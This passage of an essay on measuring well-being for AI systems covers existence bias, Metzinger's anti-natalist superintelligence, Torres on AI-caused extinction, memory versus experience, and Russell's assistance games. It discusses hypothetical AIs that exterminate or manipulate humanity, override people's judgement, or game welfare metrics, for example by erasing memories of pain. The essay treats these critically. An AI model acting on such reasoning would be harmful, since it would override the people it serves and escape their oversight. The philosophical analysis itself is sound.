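Most people want to go on living, but this is weak evidence of how good their lives are. Metzinger attributes the wish to *existence bias*, a tendency to do almost anything to prolong our own existence, even when it is not in our interest. Natural selection would favour creatures that try to stay alive whether or not they enjoy life.

How little depends on how often people with bad lives want to continue. Suppose 99% of people with good lives want to go on living. If 99% of people with bad lives do too, learning that someone wants to live gives us no information. If the figure for bad lives is 80%, the wish is weak evidence. It would raise a 50% estimate that the person's life is good to

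0.99 / (0.99 + 0.80) ≈ 55%

Some people wish they had never been born, and some in severe pain ask to die, so the instinct does not completely override experience.

The evolutionary argument therefore weakens one reason for thinking that life is good, but it gives no reason to think that life is bad. To call the wish to live a *bias*, Metzinger needs independent evidence that people would be better off not existing, so the argument still depends on its second step. His pilot also counts somewhat against the idea that evolution hides the truth from us. He suggests that people might be paralysed if they noticed how many of their moments are unpleasant, but the students in the pilot rejected more than two thirds of their moments when asked, and were surprised but not paralysed.

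People also have reasons to live besides how they feel. A parent in constant pain may want to see her children grow up, even if she knows exactly how much pain to expect. If only feelings matter, her wish is a poor guide to her interests, but on a desire theory of well-being, it helps make continued life good for her. Whether existence bias is an error therefore depends partly on what one measures.

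*What are the best defenses of human lives being worth living?*, another forum discussion, includes the argument that it is alienating and paternalistic to tell most people they are wrong about something so important to them. The same contributor notes that people may keep living out of fear or to avoid hurting others, so their choice to keep living does not prove that they value their lives. Respect for people's judgement gives an AI a strong reason not to overrule them, even if it does not show that they are right.

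### From a negative balance to ending lives

Even if someone's life has a negative balance, ending it may not help them. If their past adds up to −100 and their future would add up to +20, the whole life comes to −80, whereas dying now would leave it at −100. This is one way a life can be worth continuing even though it was not worth starting. A system that counts feelings has a reason to end a life only if the person's *future* balance would be negative.

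A negative future also doesn't justify ending life if the system can improve that future. Ending a life that would average −0.2 brings it to zero, while raising its average by 0.5 brings it to +0.3. A superintelligence that could outthink all of humanity could presumably treat much pain and depression, so Scenario 2 is a serious rival to the main scenario. It is the worse option only if improvement is impossible or if suffering has absolute priority, which would make even a very good life with one headache worse than no life.

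Metzinger's 2016 essay is more explicit about killing than his 2017 essay. Its list of six logically possible ways to minimise suffering begins with painlessly and unexpectedly killing every sentient being. A more moderate version would respect the right to life of everyone already born and only prevent new births. Metzinger warns of a "benevolent anti-natalist robot" that silently prepares to exterminate humanity for ethical reasons, and thinks we would probably want to stop such machines from reaching that conclusion.

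An anti-natalist can distinguish between preventing a life and ending one, but in a plain sum of feelings both remove hours from the total. If those hours are negative, both raise the total, and killing would score higher because it removes bad hours sooner. A system that maximised the sum would respect a right to life only if its designers added that right as a separate rule or if violating it led to worse feelings elsewhere.

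*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), by Émile Torres, is about the ethics of the final step. Torres separates *going extinct*, the process by which humanity ends, from *being extinct*, the state that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct is bad if it involves suffering or early death. Torres holds an *equivalence view*, on which nothing else about extinction is bad. On a *further-loss view*, extinction also destroys something valuable, such as future happiness, art or science. On a *pro-extinctionist view*, being extinct would be better than continuing to exist.

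Torres considers an AI that persuades everyone to stop having children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years, and notes that this resembles Metzinger's scenario. The three views differ sharply on this case but much less on killing.

| View | Everyone freely stops having children | An AI violently kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Not bad | Very bad |
| Further-loss | Very bad | Very bad, largely because of what is lost |
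| Pro-extinctionist (most versions) | Good | Very bad as a process, though the empty world is better |

Most pro-extinctionists reject mass killing. David Benatar, probably the best-known living anti-natalist, accepts a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, but not a "killing-extinction". One exception is the Gaia Liberation Front, which called for radicals to release engineered diseases to protect the environment. Someone can accept every earlier step of Metzinger's argument and still consistently hold that an AI must not kill anyone.

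Even voluntary extinction could involve a lot of suffering. Torres describes how the last generations might live with loneliness and despair, and Benatar thinks it might be justified to create some new people to make the decline more bearable. An AI that counted only the suffering it prevented by stopping births would miss the suffering of those last generations. It is also doubtful that people would be choosing freely. Torres distinguishes persuasion by good philosophical arguments from coercion, but a system that could persuade eight billion people to give up having children could probably persuade them of many other things, true or false.

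### Gloor's reply

Lukas Gloor, who wrote *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment* (2017) for a research group that studies how to reduce suffering, agrees that there are good reasons to give suffering priority and that the idea of existence bias has merit. But he objects that considering only how people feel leaves out their life goals and what gives their lives meaning.

Gloor's main objection is to the first step. Metzinger stipulates that the system understands our values and is an authority on ethics, which Gloor thinks wrongly assumes that there is one correct way to build such a system. Designers would have to specify what they mean by "ethics" or "altruism", and different specifications would lead to different conclusions. A system that inferred people's values from their choices would never discover an existence bias, because it would treat choosing to live as proof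 that living is what people value. A system designed to estimate what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent might discover one, depending on how it made their wants consistent.

The choice among the measures in earlier sections also affects whether a system would find life worse than neutral. A system that used life satisfaction and put zero at the bottom of the scale could never find a life worse than neutral. One that minimised the total number of unpleasant hours would prefer an empty world even if every life were mostly happy, since only an empty world is certain to contain no unpleasant hours. A system that used hedonic balance could reach either result, depending on the neutral point and the weight given to pain. Its designers might determine the result without noticing when they choose the labels on a rating slider.

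Metzinger denies that there are moral facts, which weakens the reply that his superintelligence would find the right specification by itself. On his account, it only makes our conflicting intuitions consistent. We think that joy is good, that suffering is more urgent, and that humanity should continue. His system gives up the intuition that humanity should continue in order to keep a strong version of the one about suffering. It could equally weaken the intuition about suffering and let humanity continue. Without moral facts, it is hard to see what would make one of these revisions correct and the other a bias.

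Gloor asks whether designers should allow an AI to conclude that our wish to continue existing is a mistake, or rule that out in advance. Ruling it out could protect a moral blind spot, and people in the past had many, but leaving it open could produce "progress" that has nothing to do with what anyone now cares about. He thinks we might accept such a conclusion if the system could convince us by honest argument alone. If it could not, someone could fairly say that it had merely applied its creators' interpretation of our values.

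For real AI development, he recommends a cooperative aim that as many people as possible can support, that involves comparatively little suffering, and that includes safeguards against catastrophic failure. Universal anti-natalism would almost certainly fail to win such broad support. Scenario 2 could win it if people with very different values could recognise the result as a good future. Under such an aim, evidence that many lives are worse than neutral would be a reason to improve them.

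## Arguments over which measure an AI should target

The measure that designers choose largely determines whether an AI would judge people's lives to be worse than neutral. More ordinary recommendations, such as which treatment a hospital offers or which holiday an assistant suggests, also depend largely on that choice. Some people think a system should improve how people feel from moment to moment. Others think it should improve what people later remember, or how they judge their lives as a whole.

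### The case for moments

The argument for targeting momentary feelings has three premises:

1. A person's welfare consists of how their life feels to them.
2. People feel their lives only moment by moment, and every moment counts, whether or not they remember it.
3. Memory misreports those moments.

If all three are true, a system meant to improve welfare should target total utility and treat memories as, at best, evidence about that total.

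Read points out that the third premise depends on a value judgement, though it seems the safest given the evidence that memory largely ignores duration. Counting deaths is enough to show that someone overestimates how many people die in plane crashes, but showing that a memory is biased requires first deciding which of two experiences was really better. If a holiday is good partly because of the story it leaves behind, someone who forgets the dull afternoons may still be right about how good the holiday was.

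Someone who favours measuring momentary experience can reply that memory sometimes misleads people by their own standards. People tended to favour the longer cold-water trial when they relied on memory, but not when Kahneman and colleagues described the two trials side by side. This is a good reply for brief pains that mean nothing to the person afterwards, but it is less convincing for a holiday or a career.

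The first premise is more controversial. It is most plausible in medicine, where pain is bad mainly because of how it feels. In *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*, Dolan and Kahneman (2008) argue that people's preferences are unlikely to be a meaningful guide to how different experiences feel, so economists valuing health should not rely on preferences alone.

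Read offers as a counterexample the Vincent van Gogh of legend, who struggled all his life to master painting and got no reward for it. His life may have felt worse from moment to moment than an unremarkable one, yet he might still have preferred it. A hedonist can accept this and say that van Gogh would have been choosing a worse life for himself for the sake of the paintings. Anyone who finds that answer implausible has a reason to reject the first premise.

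### The case for memory

In *The riddle of experience vs. memory*, a talk on happiness, Kahneman (2010) described a man who had listened to twenty minutes of glorious music on a recording that ended with a dreadful screech. The man said the noise had ruined the whole experience. Kahneman thought it had ruined only the memory, since the man had already enjoyed the music, although the memory was all he got to keep.

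One argument for the man's side is that people choose by memory. A patient who has had the same procedure from two surgeons will go back to the one whose procedure they remember as less unpleasant. A system that ignored memory would therefore keep recommending things people did not want to repeat. This is a practical problem, but it does not show that memory is the right standard, since the students who chose the longer cold-water trial were also choosing by memory.

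Another argument for targeting remembered well-being is that people can talk about, learn from and recognise as their own only the parts of their past that they remember. Kahneman estimated that a life contains about 600 million moments of roughly three seconds each, and that most of them leave no trace. Defenders of targeting momentary experience reply that pain hurts the person who feels it, even if they later forget it.

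Health economists face a version of this dispute. They often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years, which multiply each year of life by a quality score, where 1 means full health. Five years at 0.5 followed by five at 0.9 total 7, as do the same years in reverse order. Many people would rather recover than decline, but the total doesn't reflect that preference.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman asked whether people accept, and should accept, maximising health over the course of their own lives. Oliver (2017), in *Distinguishing between experienced utility and remembered utility*, discusses Hausman's arguments and concludes that policymakers should sometimes, depending on the context, consider how features such as the order of moments affect what people remember and choose. The designer of an automated system has to specify in advance which contexts call for this, or who will decide,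 whereas a committee can decide case by case.

A third argument is that remembering is itself an experience, which can last much longer than the event remembered. People who favor measuring momentary experience can accept this argument, because the pleasure of remembering also happens in moments. Whether it settles the dispute depends on how much time people spend remembering, and on whether they value their memories only for the pleasure.

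### Agony followed by amnesia

Parfit imagined a patient who needs a very painful operation without anaesthetic, after which a drug will erase the memory. The patient wakes in hospital, unsure whether the operation has happened. A nurse says it either lasted ten hours yesterday or will last one hour tomorrow. Parfit thought most of us would hope for the ten hours yesterday, even though that means more pain over our lives.

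His example mixes the effects of memory and timing, because the longer pain is in the past and the shorter one is in the future. Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*. They asked 325 adults to imagine having a brain disease that requires one of two equally effective treatments. One causes an hour of intense pain that the patient remembers after a night's sleep, and the other causes ten hours of equally intense pain that the patient never remembers. Both possible treatments were in the future for some participants and in the past for others.

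Only 12% preferred the ten forgotten hours when the treatment was still to come, compared with 34% when it was over. Among those the researchers asked what news they hoped to hear about a past treatment, the figure was 41%, not clearly different from an even split.

A system that counted only remembered pain would choose the ten forgotten hours for everyone. Most people reject that choice while a system could still act on their answer. Shardlow and colleagues note that they may also have been trying to avoid the dread of waiting for ten hours of pain, so the result does not show exactly how much weight they give to memory. The result also does not show what they would choose if the forgotten pain lasted two hours.

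In a second experiment, researchers asked 89 people about past treatment only, and let them say they had no preference. Of these, 47% chose the remembered hour, 33% chose the ten forgotten hours, and 20% had no preference. The researchers then made each person's preferred treatment longer to see when they would change their minds.

- About 60% of those who had preferred ten forgotten hours switched by the time the treatment reached 25 hours. About a quarter would not switch even at 100 hours. They made up only 8% of all participants.
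- About a quarter of those who had preferred the remembered hour switched only when it reached ten hours, the same length as the forgotten treatment. Another quarter would never switch, so they would rather remember ten hours of pain than forget them.

People in that last group seem to value having a memory even when it is unpleasant. Others take nearly the opposite view. Ten of the 29 people who preferred the forgotten treatment said they did so mainly because pain they couldn't remember had, in some sense, not happened to them.

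These pains were imagined, and opinions alone cannot settle what is good for people. But the case shows a serious problem with targeting memory alone. A hospital system with that target could replace anaesthetics with a cheaper drug that only erased the memory of pain, without lowering its score.

Someone who counts only moments could still prefer ten hours of forgotten pain to one remembered hour if the procedure is likely to leave lasting trauma. If the pain is at −8, the remembered hour adds up to −8 and the ten forgotten hours to −80, a difference of 72. If the memory lowers the person's mood by 2 points whenever it returns, the two treatments are equally bad after 36 hours of such distress. A memory that troubled someone for 15 minutes a day would reach that total in 144 days.

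### A holiday that nobody will remember

In his talk, Kahneman offered a gentler test. He asked whether you would still choose the same next holiday if you knew that at the end of it you would lose all your photographs and take a drug that erased your memory of the trip. If not, he said, the self that has experiences conflicts with the self that remembers them.

The conflict is clearest in decisions about how long a trip should be. If the second week is just as good as the first, two weeks contain twice as much pleasure as one. But the second week may add hardly any new memories, so a system that targets memory would have little reason to book it.

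Kahneman doubted that memory deserves so much influence, because people spend so little time on it. He said a three-week trip to Antarctica was clearly his best holiday, but estimated that he had spent about 25 minutes remembering it over the next four years. The trip lasted about 336 waking hours, so each minute of remembering would have to be worth about 800 minutes in Antarctica for the memories to be worth as much as the trip. He admitted that he might be less interested in revisiting memories than most people.

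Other people seem to have a larger one. Shardlow and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave up money for the chance to recall happy events, and gave up pleasant experiences to protect good memories. For example, someone might avoid returning to the village where they spent their honeymoon in case a dull second visit spoiled their memory of the first.

The test also fails to isolate the pleasure of remembering. Someone who loses the memory of a holiday loses what they learned there, the stories they would have told and part of their shared past with whoever came along. A person who would switch from a trek to a beach might care about any of these rather than the pleasure of remembering. An assistant could still usefully ask the question before booking anything, because a person who would choose the same trip either way has no conflict for the assistant to resolve.

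### Counting memories as later moments

Read separates two things that memory does. It serves as a yardstick when someone judges how good an experience was, and it is a source of new feelings when they relive the experience. Anyone who counts moments should include those new feelings, and Kahneman agreed in 1999 that they must count. Much of the dispute then becomes a matter of arithmetic:

hours of remembering needed = points lost during the event ÷ points gained per hour of remembering

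The formula also applies to bad memories. If the man enjoyed each of the twenty minutes of music at +6, he gained 120 points. An hour of annoyance that lowered his mood by 2 points would cancel that gain. The screech could therefore ruin the whole experience, as he complained it had, but only if he stayed annoyed for long enough.

A gruelling climb that someone later treasures might consist of ten hours at −3 and one hour on the summit at +8, for a total of −22. A quiet day at home would have given the climber eleven hours at +1, for a total of 11, which is 33 points more. If remembering the climb raises the climber's mood by 2 points, it takes 16.5 hours of remembering to make up the difference, or 198 recollections of five minutes each. That would take almost four years at one recollection a week, and about 158 years at the rate at which Kahneman remembered Antarctica.

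The answer changes if the climb also slightly raises the climber's well-being the rest of the time, perhaps by making them a little more confident. An increase of only 0.01 points in every waking hour would make up for the 33 points in about seven months. Under the assumptions used earlier for experience sampling, detecting that increase would take about 226,000 independent answers before the climb and as many after it, which is too many for any practical study of one person.

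Treating memories as later moments therefore removes the conflict in principle for anyone who values memories only for how they feel, but the designer must then calculate a sum that depends on effects too small to measure.

It also leaves several disagreements unresolved. Suppose a second climber turned back early but falsely remembers reaching the top, and enjoys the memory just as much. A sum of feelings gives the false memory the same value as a true one. Or suppose the first climber reaches the summit and dies in an avalanche on the way down. The climber will have no memories to offset the ten hard hours, but might still have thought the day worthwhile.

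The hardest case is a climber who lives to be ninety, rarely thinks about the mountain and still says the climb was worth it. An analyst could add up the climber's feelings during every moment of the climb and every recollection of it, and get a negative total. Someone who accepts the argument for moments will say the climber is mistaken, while someone who thinks people have authority over the meaning of their own past will say the total leaves out what mattered, and more data about the climber's feelings would not settle the disagreement.

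### Building with more than one measure

A designer who cannot settle the dispute might try to combine the measures. Suppose an assistant is choosing a holiday for someone and can predict, on a scale from 0 to 10, how the trip will feel and how the person will remember it.

| Option | Feelings at the time | Later memory |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 5 | 5 |
| Beach | 8 | 5 |
| City | 7 | 6 |
| Trek | 4 | 10 |

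The predictions stay the same in every row of the next table, but the recommendation changes with the design.

| Design | Recommendation | Who settles a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Feelings only | Beach | The developer, by choosing the measure |
| Memory only | Trek | The developer, by choosing the measure |
| Average with equal weights | Trek | Whoever sets the weights |
| Average with feelings counting double | Beach | Whoever sets the weights |
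| Best feelings, with memory at least 6 | City | Whoever sets the limit |
| Act only where the measures agree | Beach or city, with no ranking between them | The person, or whoever chose the default |
| Stay uncertain and ask | Whatever the person prefers | The person, when the assistant asks |

Targeting a single measure lets people see what the system is trying to do and predict its mistakes. For example, if the system targets how people remember their experiences, an auditor knows to check for pain that people have forgotten. But the system ignores everything the measure omits, which leads to the failures described earlier, such as staged endings and sedation.

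An AI could target a weighted sum of several measures. This ensures that it does not ignore any of them completely, and it limits the harm if one turns out to be the wrong standard. But a gain on one measure can offset a loss on another. With equal weights, a miserable trip that scored 0 for feelings and 10 for memory would score the same as staying at home. A system searching for high scores will also tend to raise whichever component is easiest to raise.

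The weights are hard to justify because nothing shows that a point of feeling is worth a point of memory. They are also easy to overlook. In the example, doubling the weight on feelings changes the recommendation from the trek to the beach, and the person taking the holiday would probably never know that someone had chosen the weights.

An AI could target one measure while keeping another within limits. This prevents the worst trades, because good memories could never justify letting feelings fall below a set level. Limits suit cases where people agree on what is unacceptable but not on what is best. For instance, a hospital could try to leave patients with good memories as long as no procedure caused more pain than the standard one. That rule would forbid adding a mildly painful ending to improve the memory.

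The drawback of limits is that a tiny difference on one measure can outweigh a large difference on another. A trip that scored 6.9 for feelings and 9 for memory would lose to the city, which scores 7 and 6, because the system gives no credit for memory beyond the limit. A minimum of 5 for feelings would rule out the trek for everyone, including people who love trekking. Letting each person set their own limits would help, as long as the system could not persuade them to loosen those limits.

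An AI system can be designed to act only when its action would make none of the measures worse. This protects people if the designer is wrong about which measure is right, but it also means the system often does nothing. In his talk, Kahneman put the correlation between life satisfaction and experienced happiness at about 0.5. That figure compares people rather than actions, but if the effects of a system's possible actions followed bell curves with the same correlation, one measure would improve while the other worsened in a third of cases.

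Some of those cases are among the most important. Finding an unemployed person a job greatly improves their life satisfaction but may slightly lower their average enjoyment of the day, so this system would not help them. Doing nothing is not neutral, because it leaves the person unemployed. Whoever defines "doing nothing" therefore has a lot of influence, even though the system looks modest.

### Staying uncertain and asking

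The computer scientist Stuart Russell rejects giving a machine a fixed objective. His paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* proposes three principles instead: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Researchers make this precise with *assistance games*, in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's payoff, but only the person knows what that payoff is. The robot starts by assigning a probability to each possible payoff, then updates these probabilities as it watches what the person does. Its uncertainty can give it a reason to ask. For example, suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the trek would be worth +10 to someone and a 40% chance that it would be worth −20,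 compared with staying at home.

| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Book the trek without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Never book it | 0 |
| Ask, if the person always knows | 0.6 × 10 = +6 |
| Ask, if the person is wrong a quarter of the time | 0.45 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = +2.5 |

Asking is worth more than either alternative even when the person is fairly unreliable, provided that the gain outweighs the interruption. Similarly, an uncertain machine has an incentive to let people switch it off, since they would do so mainly when it was about to do something they didn't want. Russell adds that such a machine will generally avoid changing things whose value it doesn't know. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he pointed out that people are uncertain about their own preferences too. He had never tried durian, a fruit that some people love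 and others find disgusting, so he didn't know whether he would like it.

This design protects people from a system that is confident in the wrong measure. It also allows for the differences Shardlow and colleagues found, since no single trade-off between pain and memory would have satisfied all their participants. According to Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell said he knew of nobody working on alignment who expects to put one universal set of values into a machine.

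However, asking people does not show whether moments or memories matter more for their *welfare*. Russell's machine targets preferences, so its designers have already chosen something close to a desire theory of well-being. If they wanted it to target welfare instead, and no behaviour could reveal which measure of welfare was correct, its uncertainty would stop being useful. Russell notes that a machine can average over uncertainty it cannot resolve. A system that was half confident in moments and half confident in memory would then act like the one with equal weights, and book the trek without asking.

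Learning from people's choices also favours some measures over others. If people choose by how they remember experiences, a system that learns from their choices will learn to improve memories. Russell does not assume that people always choose well. The Go champion Lee Sedol made losing moves against the program AlphaGo, and it would be absurd to conclude that he wanted to lose. Those moves can be identified as mistakes because everyone agrees on what counts as winning at Go, but there is no such agreement about well-being. When a student chooses the longer cold-water trial, which involves more pain but leaves a better memory, a system can interpret the choice either as a mistake about pain or as a real preference for the better memory. To decide between them, it would need to know whether to measure well-being by experience or by memory, which is the question in dispute.

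Mitrouchev is less worried about relying on choices, arguing that there is not yet significant evidence that what people choose differs from what they later experience, and that economists might have to return to choices as their measure of welfare. The cold-water experiment seems to show such a difference, though only for a brief pain in a laboratory. Even if the difference is rare, an AI system could encounter it often enough to matter, because it would look for options that people approve of.

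A system that defers to the person also has to decide which of their judgments counts when they change their mind. The climber may be excited before the climb, beg to stop six hours up, and be grateful a year later that nobody let them. One solution is to let people decide beforehand when the system should ignore their later complaints, as they sometimes do with a human guide. But halfway up, the climber may have learned something they didn't know at the start, such as how much their knee would hurt.

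Russell lists changing preferences among the open problems. A designer must decide how a system should act for someone whose preferences will change, and must ensure that the system gains nothing by making that person's preferences easier to satisfy. Another open problem is what to do when an action affects several people. If one member of a family wants to go trekking and three want to go to the beach, asking each of them reveals the conflict but doesn't resolve it. The designer needs a rule for comparing different people's preferences, and must decide whether to count the preferences of someone who enjoys other people's misery.

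### Should an AI maximise welfare at all?

All these arguments are about how to measure people's welfare, and they might seem to leave out the earlier question of whether an AI should pursue it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes four linked assumptions behind much alignment research, including that a system serving one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences. It finds that most approaches assume at least two of the four.

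One objection is that helpers normally have limited roles. An accountant hired to do an unhappily married client's taxes would overstep by secretly arranging for the couple to separate, even if both of them ended up happier. On this view, an assistant that plans someone's holiday also has no right to reorganise their life, however accurately it measures well-being.

In the podcast interview, Russell answered that autonomy is part of what people want. He accepted that machines might govern better than people in a narrow sense, with less crime and better health, but thought the loss of autonomy would be dramatic. He said a machine that understood this would hold back, much as parents eventually tell a child to tie their own shoelaces. The interviewer, Lucas Perry, was less sure that people value autonomy for itself and suggested it might mainly be a means to other goals.

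The answer works only for some targets. A system that maximises preference satisfaction can give weight to autonomy because people want it, but one that maximises momentary feelings can do so only when losing autonomy feels bad. Russell himself worried that people might lose their autonomy too gradually to notice. A system that maximises remembered feelings would have the same problem, since people who never noticed the loss would have nothing unpleasant to remember.

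Even for preferences, the answer treats a right as one good to be weighed against others. If the accountant's client merely *liked* making their own decisions, a large enough gain in happiness could outweigh that preference. Most people think the decision belongs to the client, however large the gain. A designer who agrees could prohibit some actions, such as deceiving the user or acting without consent, and let the system improve welfare only within those limits. This gives up some gains in welfare, but it also reduces the damage an error in the measure can do.

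An AI that refuses to maximise well-being still needs to measure it. If someone asks an assistant which of two jobs to take, a useful reply has to include some prediction of how each might turn out. The assistant could report, without ranking the jobs, that the first would probably bring more pleasant days and that people who take jobs like the second tend to be more satisfied with their lives. The person would then decide how much each prediction matters. The assistant would still influence the decision through what it chose to predict and which job it described first.
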